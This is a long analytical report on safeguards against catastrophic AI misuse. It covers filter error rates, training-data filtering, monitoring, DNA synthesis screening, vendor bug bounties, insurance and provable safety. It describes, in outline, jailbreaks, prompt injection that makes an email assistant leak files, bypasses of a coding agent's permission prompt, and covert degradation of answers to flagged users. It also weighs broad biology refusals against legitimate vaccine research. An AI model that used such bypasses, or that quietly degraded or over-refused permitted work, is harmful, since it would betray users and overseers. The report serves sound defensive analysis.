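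A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't make the content true. Russian state media could put a valid signature on a misleading article. The Turkish company's fake Malaysian news site took articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets and removed the attribution. An unsigned copy like this would stand out only if readers expected every honest news site to sign its articles.

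## Catastrophic misuse: rare events, severe losses and steps outside the computer

Advice about a biological weapon can do harm only after its reader has obtained the materials, succeeded at the laboratory work and released the weapon, whereas a misleading article can do harm as soon as somebody believes it. These steps happen in laboratories and supply chains, so an AI agent's sandbox has no effect on them. Very large cyberattacks can also be catastrophic, but they have to pass through their victims' networks, where the usual defences against intrusion apply.

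Very few people would try to cause mass casualties, but one successful attempt could be catastrophic. Even small attacks can do serious harm. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which infected 22 people and killed five. About 32,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million.

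### Why an error rate that suits spam is too high here

For weapons, it helps to add a factor to Amer and colleagues' expected-loss formula for the chance that a text that gets past the filter leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The table uses invented figures to compare two filters with the same error rate. In the right-hand column, an "attempt" means everything one person tries in a year.

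| | Spam filter | Filter against weapons advice |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious attempts a year | 1 billion | 10 |
| Share that the filter misses | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Attempts that get through, on average | 1 million | 0.01 |
| Chance that one of these causes the loss | Certain | 1 in 100 |
| Loss each time | 1 cent | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss a year | $10,000 | $100 million |

Bringing the second figure down to $10,000 would require a filter that misses only one attempt in 10 million. Nobody could confirm that rate by testing, because even if the filter blocked every attempt, 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent attempts. Anthropic's most recent published classifier test had 198,000. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* likewise argues that a biosecurity system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds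 the gap.

The risk is also hard to estimate from experience. A spam filter's operator has a million mistakes a year to learn from, but the operator of the other filter would expect one attack in 10,000 years. A long period without an attack is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is that low. Even if the true risk were 5% a year, there would be a 60% chance of no attack in the first ten years.

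Such a large possible loss can justify many more false alarms. In the example, halving the filter's misses would save an expected $50 million a year. If each wrongly refused request cost its sender $1, the provider could refuse almost 50 million more harmless requests a year and still do more good than harm. This is the best argument for safeguards as broad as those on Fable 5's biology answers. The argument is much weaker if the refused requests come from people developing vaccines, because each refusal may then cost far more than $1.

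Nobody knows the true inputs. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $1 million. The calculation is still useful because it multiplies its factors together, so reducing any one of them tenfold reduces the expected loss tenfold. A DNA supplier that turns away nine out of ten dangerous orders could therefore reduce the expected loss as much as a filter that misses a tenth as many requests. This optimistically assumes that people who get past the filter are no better than others at deceiving the supplier.

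### Five safeguards that developers use

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report, describes five current practices. Developers apply two to the model itself (post-training and filtering its training data) and two to the service (monitoring and access control). The fifth, evaluation before release, helps them decide whether to release the model and with which of the other safeguards.

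#### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training text. Someone still has to judge which documents are dangerous, but they do so before training, and their judgement does not depend on what a user later claims.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They wanted the models to lack "proxy" knowledge, biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to what a weapon maker would need. Software first checked each document against a list of terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. In one version, a classifier then checked the remaining documents meant for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

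The word list alone removed 9.4% of the documents from that last stage, and the word list and classifier together removed 5.0%. So nearly half of the documents the word list removed were acceptable, according to the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject, as someone with an open-weight model might do. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, while earlier safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. This makes filtering especially valuable for open-weight models.

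The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use the missing information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this when they supplied the information to filtered models, as a search tool might. None of the defences they tested held when they both supplied the information and trained the model further.

Larger models may also work out what the filter removed from their training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of apparently harmless data. It adds that knowledge of pathogens helps people develop vaccines, so a thorough filter may make the model worse at medicine.

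#### Post-training

After the main training, a developer trains the model on examples of good answers, including refusals, and rewards answers that people or other models prefer. The model then declines many harmful requests without any outside filter.

A model's refusals work much less well against people trying to get around them. In Anthropic's automated test on chemical weapons, the model refused only 14% of the attacks before the company added classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. This helps explain why refusals are so easy to remove from an open-weight model.

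Other methods target the model's harmful abilities directly. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues found that it complements filtering, because it offers some protection when the prompt supplies the information that filtering removed. Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, but the Frontier Model Forum says people may be able to reverse it with modest effort.

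The Forum also lists the experimental idea of teaching the model plausible but false instructions for dangerous procedures. An attacker might waste months on them, but an honest researcher could receive the same false answers and have no reason to doubt them.

#### Monitoring

A biological weapons project would take much longer than a conversation, so monitoring whole accounts over weeks or months is especially useful here.

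OpenAI acts on whole accounts as well as individual messages. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI applied its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks when it released GPT-5. The safeguards included refusal training, real-time classifiers and account-level enforcement. OpenAI also used safety identifiers, which help it distinguish the individual users of a business customer's product. Without them, a suspicious series of requests from one user could go unnoticed among requests from thousands of others using the same app.

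The best published numbers come from Anthropic's classifier tests, in which testers sought answers to a fixed set of questions. The testers weren't trying to conceal a long project in ordinary work, so the numbers don't measure how well monitoring would detect one. Bengio and colleagues note that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about safeguards and monitoring, which makes their systems hard to compare.

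The hardest part is deciding which patterns are suspicious. A doctoral student may ask about the same pathogen for three years, test the limits of what the model will answer, and ask increasingly specific questions. But companies can afford to have people review such cases. If a monitor wrongly flags 10,000 accounts a year and each takes an hour to review, the reviews would take about six employees. That would be too expensive for spam, but it is a small expense compared with an expected loss of $100 million.

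The Frontier Model Forum also describes an experimental response that it calls tar pitting. The provider secretly slows down or worsens its answers to a suspicious user instead of refusing. This avoids telling an attacker which request gave them away, but a researcher flagged by mistake would not know anything was wrong and could not appeal.

#### Access control

Besides verifying users, a provider can release a model in stages, starting with a small, closely monitored group. It can also block network addresses in sanctioned countries, but this fixed rule fails when users disguise their location.

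Access control matters most for specialised biological models, which developers train on data such as DNA and protein sequences. These models can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains, so protection depends mostly on controls outside the model. The review describes access as the most important layer of control because it determines whether anybody can enforce the others.

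BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the survey by Bengio and colleagues, reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. Of the highest-performing tools, 23% have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open-source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools therefore has high potential for misuse and is fully open-source. A company could put strict controls on its chatbot without affecting any of these tools.

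#### Evaluations before release

An evaluation estimates what a model would enable, but it blocks nothing by itself.

One of the largest such studies, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), asked 527 people without expert knowledge to write attack plans, which 67 experts then assessed. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The framework calls for measurable criteria that researchers fix before collecting data, so that they can't reinterpret an inconvenient result afterwards. The model's developer used the findings to add training examples targeting the weak points and to update its content moderation.

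But experts who grade a plan are judging a text. They can't tell whether its author could carry it out in a laboratory.

### What is known about uplift

Language models are already very good at answering written questions about biology. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Models also help beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, where novices with and without access did about equally well.

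#### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

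The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the three core tasks in advance as the main outcome.

| | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and language models (77 people) |
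|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in any single task when the analysis included all participants. But some results suggested a modest benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days earlier. More of its members also completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

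The range is wide because so few people finished. One or two lucky participants could have changed the main result, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, which ran the trial. Active Site thinks the data make a large effect unlikely, but that measuring the effect precisely would require a bigger sample.

The benefit may have been small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, which supports this explanation. Another possible reason is that the models were often wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently suggested incorrect materials for one task. A later analysis of the transcripts by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire,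 also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so this obstacle could shrink faster than the need for practical skill.

#### Developers' thresholds

Developers set thresholds of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues quote several judgements from 2025. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having high biological and chemical ability. Google DeepMind thought a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's threshold within a few months.

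Anthropic has since used two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The trial does not contradict these judgements, because a result that is not statistically significant does not establish that there is no effect. For the main outcome, the data are compatible with the model group succeeding at anything from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so a company could not use them to rule out significant help. The trial tested whether there was enough evidence to conclude that models help, whereas Anthropic's 2025 judgement concerned whether there was enough to conclude that they don't. The evidence can be insufficient for either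 conclusion.

The trial measured the average benefit to beginners, but a catastrophe could come from the most skilled or persistent person among thousands. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 concerns well-resourced groups, whose members may already have the practical skills that the students lacked. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much models from late 2026 would help the same students.

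Still, the trial is a reason to be cautious about alarming benchmark scores. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, and were allowed to keep trying, but about 94% of participants did not complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and buy the materials without arousing suspicion.

### Where fixed rules return

Most people who need DNA with a particular sequence order it from a company. They send the sequence as a text file, and the company makes and ships the molecules. Like a tool call, the order has definite fields, including the sequence, the customer's name and a delivery address. An attacker would also have to submit the order through an interface that someone else owns.

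The supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and decides whether to fill, delay or reject the order. This screening does not depend on whether the customer got the sequence from a textbook, a closed chatbot or an open-weight model run at home, so it still works when the developer's safeguards have failed or never existed.

Software can compare a sequence with a database by a fixed rule, but scientists have to judge what belongs in the database. When an order matches, somebody also has to judge whether the customer has a good reason for it, as a vaccine laboratory often does. The supplier has better evidence for that decision than a chatbot's provider, because it can confirm that the institution exists and send the parcel only there.

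#### From resemblance to function

A study published in *Science* in October 2025 showed that a rule based on resemblance has the same weakness as a word list. The researchers used AI to redesign proteins and tested on computers whether suppliers' screening software still flagged the sequences. Hindustan Times reports that the software missed some. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Before the study appeared, screening companies wrote and distributed fixes that improved detection.

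This episode is encouraging because the people who found the flaw told those who could fix it before telling anyone else. It also shows that screening needs continual maintenance. Software that passes a test today may miss designs produced by next year's models, so somebody has to pay for updates and make sure suppliers install them.

A US government standard was to require DNA suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to screen sequences for dangerous functions as well as for resemblance to known threats. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The standard makes screening depend somewhat more on judgement, because software can check exactly whether two sequences match but can only estimate what an unfamiliar sequence will do in a living body.

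#### The law at the end of 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in an open letter urging the United States to require it. The letter is welcome, though ChinaTalk notes that the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, and so little of it on the AI companies.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It replaced a 2024 framework and comes fully into force in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements; it was published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers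 must verify their customers, screen orders above a minimum length with NIST-approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

Some laboratories have benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on the spot, so no outside company receives an order. NSTM-6 requires these machines to have a built-in check that refuses any job an approved screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The rule covers only new machines. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, is worried about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer replacements, but doesn't require them to.

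Violating NSTM-6 can immediately end a researcher's funding, exclude them from federal money for up to five years, and count against their whole institution. NIST will test suppliers and their software instead of relying on suppliers' own claims, but it may not get the funding its duties depend on.

The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover anyone who works without federal money. A supplier with both federally funded and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but one with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy. NTI therefore wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would do some of this.

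A US law would still leave much of the market uncovered, since China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk suggests that the US and Chinese governments include screening in their talks on AI, because it is narrow and relatively easy to verify. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects that conditions for selling in the US market could spread screening abroad even without a treaty.

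The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Some suppliers would still fill a dangerous order if these targets were met. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers those are. That is sensible, but it also makes it harder for the public to learn which companies screen badly.

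#### Automated laboratories

A person who lacks practical skill might try to have a machine do the work. Some companies run highly automated laboratories that perform experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to such a laboratory earlier in 2026. Over six rounds of experiments, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running.

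This could eventually remove part of the obstacle that stopped most of the students in the trial. But it also means that the laboratory work goes through an interface that a company owns. The company can verify its customers, screen any DNA they want to use, and refuse to run experiments it has not approved for them. The same rules would apply to a person and to an AI agent acting for one.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests licences, audits or other oversight for these laboratories, with the strongest checks on those offering the most powerful services. It warns that regulation tends to lag behind automation, and that attackers may look for a laboratory without such checks or try to build their own.

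#### Chemicals and preparation for an outbreak

Chemical weapons don't require DNA, so synthesis screening doesn't help against most of them. The closest equivalent is controlling precursors, the ingredients used to make such weapons. Governments already restrict trade in many of them under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A seller can check a substance against a list and verify the buyer, but many precursors also have ordinary industrial uses, so the seller again has to judge what the buyer wants them for.

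Gronvall regards DNA screening as necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other pandemic defences. In the expected-loss calculation, these defences reduce the size of the loss instead of its probability. They would also help against a natural outbreak, and they work even if nobody recognised the attacker in advance.

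## What vendors guarantee and what they disclaim

AI developers work hard to block weapons advice, but they don't promise to block all of it. They make firmer commitments about some other failures. The difference is clearest in their bug bounty rules, because a company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to define what counts as a flaw.

### One assistant, two failures

Suppose an AI assistant can read its users' email and files. In one case, the assistant follows a planted instruction in a stranger's email and sends the stranger a user's private files. In another, a user talks the assistant into explaining how to make a nerve agent.

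Under its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft would rate Monday's hijacking "Critical" if the user did nothing to trigger it and "Important" if it needed a click. Tuesday's answer would be a content-related issue. Microsoft classes such issues as in or out of scope for investigation, but "at this stage" does not rate their severity. The list of these issues includes advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that contains information not readily available to the public.

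The ratings rank failures by security impact rather than by the worst possible outcome, which would put a nerve agent far above the stolen files. Investigators can usually establish security impact from records. They can confirm from a server log that one user's files went to somebody else, but they can't use it to determine whether a chemistry explanation will help anyone to kill.

In a guide to jailbreaks, Microsoft also describes harmful content shown to a single user as a limited incident. It considers the incident more severe if the system can take automated actions or show the content to other people. This ranking is reasonable for an insult, but much less so for weapons advice, because the user may be the attacker and the victims may never have used the product.

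### What bug bounties pay for

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 20 October 2026, normally pays up to $30,000 for code injection and up to $8,000 for hijacking. Google opened an AI bug bounty in October 2025 that pays up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code.

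| Company | Examples of what the bounty covers | What it excludes | Where content problems go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hijacking that affects other users, faulty access control | Content issues, hijacking that affects only the attacker | A reporting portal, normally without payment |
| Google, according to SecurityWeek | Changing a victim's account, stealing data | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment issues | Feedback tools inside each product |
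| OpenAI | Hijacking that works at least half the time, evading account bans | General jailbreaks | Occasional private campaigns, for example on biological risks |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | An email address and a separate bounty |

Google excludes prompt injection by name but pays for reports of attacks that steal a victim's data, so an attack's effect seems to matter more than its technique. OpenAI's 50% requirement makes reports easier to check, but it doesn't measure harm. A planted instruction that hijacks 10% of the agents that read it would not qualify, even though it would have about 100 victims if 1,000 agents read it.

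A company that excludes a problem from one bounty may still care about it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. That is over four times what Microsoft normally pays for the most serious hijacking. But participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, so the public depends largely on Anthropic to learn how many jailbreaks participants found.

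Code-enforced controls fail as well. In May 2026, Anthropic was working on a broad fix for ways to bypass the permission prompt that Claude Code shows users before running a command. It warned researchers that new reports would probably duplicate known ones. The difference is that Anthropic treats these bypasses as defects and expects to repair them.

### Risks that vendors call inherent

Some vendors exclude agent failures that look much more like security problems. Open WebUI is a program for running a private AI chat service. Its *Agentic Application Risks* describes hijacked goals, poisoned memory and misused tools as inherent to autonomous agents. Open WebUI's makers don't accept a report as a vulnerability if its only impact is that somebody persuaded an agent to misuse a tool it already had permission to use.

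Open WebUI treats a defect in one of its own tools, such as a missing access check that lets an agent read another user's data, as a vulnerability. A report is out of scope if the tool works as designed and the agent uses it destructively, however serious the damage.

This rule works for sorting reports, but it gives the vendor a lot of discretion over what "as designed" means. A tool that can delete 10,000 files without confirmation may work exactly as designed, and many customers would still call the design defective. Open WebUI treats the lack of limits on such actions as a matter of configuration and hardening. It does disable tools by default for non-administrators, and warns that enabling them is equivalent to giving a user command-line access to the server.

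Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) assesses the company's Agent Governance Toolkit against ten risks identified by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. In April 2026, Microsoft found that the toolkit partly covered nine of the risks and fully mitigated none. The tenth, model theft, was out of scope because the toolkit doesn't host models. Microsoft used OWASP's 2023 categories, although a newer edition existed. It says the assessment is not an outside audit.

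The label "partly covered" includes very different kinds of limits. Several of the toolkit's detectors existed but weren't connected to anything that could block an action, and Microsoft thought a single engineering effort could close many of these gaps. But the toolkit's prompt-injection detector looked for known English phrases and missed paraphrases. Connecting it to a blocking mechanism wouldn't help it catch them, because recognising a paraphrase requires a judgement about meaning.

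### Contracts

Cloud contracts typically guarantee that a service will be available for a stated share of each month, and give the customer a credit if it isn't. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Software can measure availability without interpreting the service's answers, so a service can meet its target while answering a fraudster's requests.

Providers usually promise much less about the answers. They tend to supply the service "as is", cap the damages a customer can claim, and make the customer responsible for using it lawfully. Open WebUI also says that its description of its security controls is not a warranty or a contractual commitment.

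A provider can also promise to pay for a harm without promising to prevent it. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot services against copyright claims over the services' output, and to pay any resulting judgments, provided the customers used its built-in filters. It did not claim that the filters would catch every copied passage.

### Insurance

Insurers also cover events they can't prevent, but many are trying to avoid covering some AI losses. In January 2026, three optional exclusions became available for US general liability policies, which cover claims that a business has injured somebody or damaged their property. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed to use these exclusions or their own equivalents,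 according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

Rosanes also cites a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. These records come from insurers' filings with the states, so they don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expected this to remain unclear at least until policies came up for renewal.

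National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, it could exclude a claim over a fraud in which only the criminal used AI. A court might read it more narrowly, since courts generally interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

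Cyber insurance, which covers a business's losses from events such as break-ins, is more favourable to victims. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) says that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access by a person or a program, and that AI exclusions are not yet common. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), leading cyber insurers now expressly cover payments that a deepfake tricked an employee into making. But a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

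The company whose agent caused the damage is in a weaker position. Stewarts notes that the company's own cyber policy won't automatically cover an attack on somebody else. Infosecurity Magazine points out that a policy designed to cover intrusions may also not pay when a company's own agent uses valid credentials to delete the company's data.

New insurance policies are starting to fill these gaps. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes one from Cowbell that covers agents that exceed their authority. It will be available to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is far less than the potential liabilities of the largest developers, which specialist insurers estimate at tens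 or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Their estimate deserves some caution because they sell insurance.

Insurers can cover a risk such as house fires if they can reasonably estimate how often losses occur and if most of the losses are independent. AI losses may not be independent, because a flaw in a popular model could affect all its customers at once. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. The exclusions are therefore better evidence that insurers find AI losses hard to price than evidence that any particular safeguard works badly.

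### Reasons that vendors give

**"Harmful" has no exact definition.** Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from 2024, explains that a valid bug is harder to define when people give a system its inputs and much of its configuration in ordinary language. Microsoft considers how deep an answer goes, how publicly available the information is and the nature of the interaction. Two careful reviewers could weigh these factors differently, but they should agree on whether a file reached the wrong person.

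A programmer can add a missing access check and test that it works, but no single patch fixes a content problem. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google's response to content problems involves "long-term, model-wide safety training". OpenAI will consider rewarding reports of flaws outside its listed categories if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have "discrete remediation steps". Retraining to stop one jailbreak can also make a model refuse other requests it used to answer, as Anthropic found when it blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported.

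**Attackers can find another way.** Google says there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible. Microsoft reports that people regularly discover new variations of the attacks it blocks. (The impossibility theorems point the same way, but none of these companies cites them in its bounty rules.)

**Customers control the configuration.** Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and other software on the computer may then run the edited files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on this mode responsible for the result. Microsoft likewise excludes flaws that depend on a user's configuration or actions. These positions are fair when the customer has made an informed choice, but less convincing when the vendor's default is unsafe, as when Microsoft's toolkit allowed every action if nobody had loaded a policy.

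Google also gives administrative reasons. It pays only the first person to report a bug, but can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Staff who can't reproduce the behavior in a report may not know whether the report is wrong or the behavior occurs once in 100 attempts. They would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Reasons that have to be inferred

None of the bounty rules lists the user's hidden purpose as a reason for excluding content, although Anthropic gave a similar reason for the broad cyber classifiers on Fable 5. Hidden purpose is still a strong reason not to guarantee the outcome. A provider that promised never to help a fraudster could break its promise by writing the Larkfield payment reminder, and no one could tell from the request or the answer.

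Legal liability is probably another reason, though the bounty rules don't mention it. A written guarantee gives an injured customer something to sue over, and even a small fraction of the insurers' estimate would justify caution. But fear of lawsuits doesn't easily explain why a company pays bounties for hijacking and not for jailbreaks, since neither payment promises customers anything, and the technical reasons explain that difference better. Legal caution better explains "as is" clauses, which cover good and bad software alike.

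### What 3,000 successful tests would show

Suppose a provider tests a filter with 3,000 attacks and it blocks every one. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

A filter with a failure rate above about 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The provider can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the filter's failure rate is below about 0.1%.

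A 0.1% failure rate might be acceptable for a spam filter, but it may be far too high for a system meant to block weapons advice. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm that such a system's failure rate was low enough.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 attacks are 30 attacks reworded 100 times each, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the provider has the equivalent of 30 tests. The result then supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. Similarly, a provider that finds 20 failures, trains the filter on them and repeats the same 3,000 attacks may get a perfect score without making the filter better at stopping new ones.

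Even 3,000 independent tests measure how often a filter fails only for attacks like the ones tested. If every test was a direct request in English, the provider couldn't use the results to estimate how often the filter fails on coded messages or on a project spread over several accounts. Attackers choose their methods, so they may concentrate on those the testers left out.

Testing has the same statistical limit for code-enforced controls. If an address check refuses 3,000 unlisted addresses, that result alone supports only the claim that its failure rate is below 0.1%. Vendors can make the stronger promise because an engineer can read the code and show that it refuses every unlisted address, including those nobody tested.

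### Could anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro apply the same kind of reasoning to whole AI systems. They argue that developers should build powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements set by people, and that no other approach can guarantee control. Their case relies on the fact that a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. An untrusted AI could write a program together with a proof that it meets the requirements, and a small, well-understood checker could then verify the proof.

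*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task of guaranteeing safety into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a claim that harm is impossible.

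All three parts are manageable for an agent that may email only the addresses on a list. The specification is the list, and the world model has to describe the agent's outgoing messages and the routes they can take. An agent that must not help fraudsters would need a specification that defines fraud and a world model that predicts what a stranger will do with an email. Nobody knows how to write either accurately enough for a useful proof.

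The main objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor works as described, so a flaw in the processor can make the software misbehave even though the proof contains no mistake.

Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that a system could monitor for signs that its world model was wrong and shut down. This is a good reply for accidents but a weaker one for misuse, because an attacker can search for differences between the model and the world, and may find one that the monitor also misses.

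Proofs could make sandboxes and permission checks much more reliable. They could rule out coding errors like the one that let participants in Anthropic's contest receive extra text after the classifier had flagged an answer. But they couldn't show that the classifier had flagged the right answers unless someone first defined which answers it should flag.

### What a provider can promise instead

A provider that can't guarantee an outcome can still make commitments that a customer can check.

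| Promise that a provider could not reliably keep | Promise that it could keep | How a customer could check |
|---|---|---|
| "The model will never write a phishing email" | To publish the share of new test attacks that succeed, together with the share of harmless requests refused | Have an outside laboratory repeat the test |
| "Nobody will find a jailbreak" | To respond to a serious report within 24 hours and test a fix within a week | Compare the dates |
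| "Our safeguards are secure" | To let an outside auditor examine the configuration, logs and test results every year | Read the auditor's report |
| "The model cannot contribute to a catastrophe" | To publish a safety case and revise it when its assumptions change | Examine the argument and its evidence |

Anthropic already promises to acknowledge reports to its public bounty within three business days, though it sets no deadline for a fix. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test AI systems in simulations before selling a policy, which amounts to an informal audit. These tests can become out of date when the provider changes the model, so a contract should require new ones after major updates.

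A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. (The alerts that Anthropic calls Safety Cases are unrelated.) A developer might argue that its model adds little to the risk of a biological attack because classifiers block most harmful answers, account monitoring catches most persistent attempts, and DNA suppliers screen orders. The developer would give evidence for each claim and state what would undermine it, such as a new universal jailbreak or a supplier that doesn't screen. It would also have to consider whether the same attackers could evade several of the safeguards.

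### A disclaimer is not a test result

A vendor might write the same disclaimer for a filter that misses half of all attacks and for one that misses one in 10,000. So the lack of a guarantee is almost no evidence that a safeguard fails, and a customer who wants to know how well it works needs measurements.

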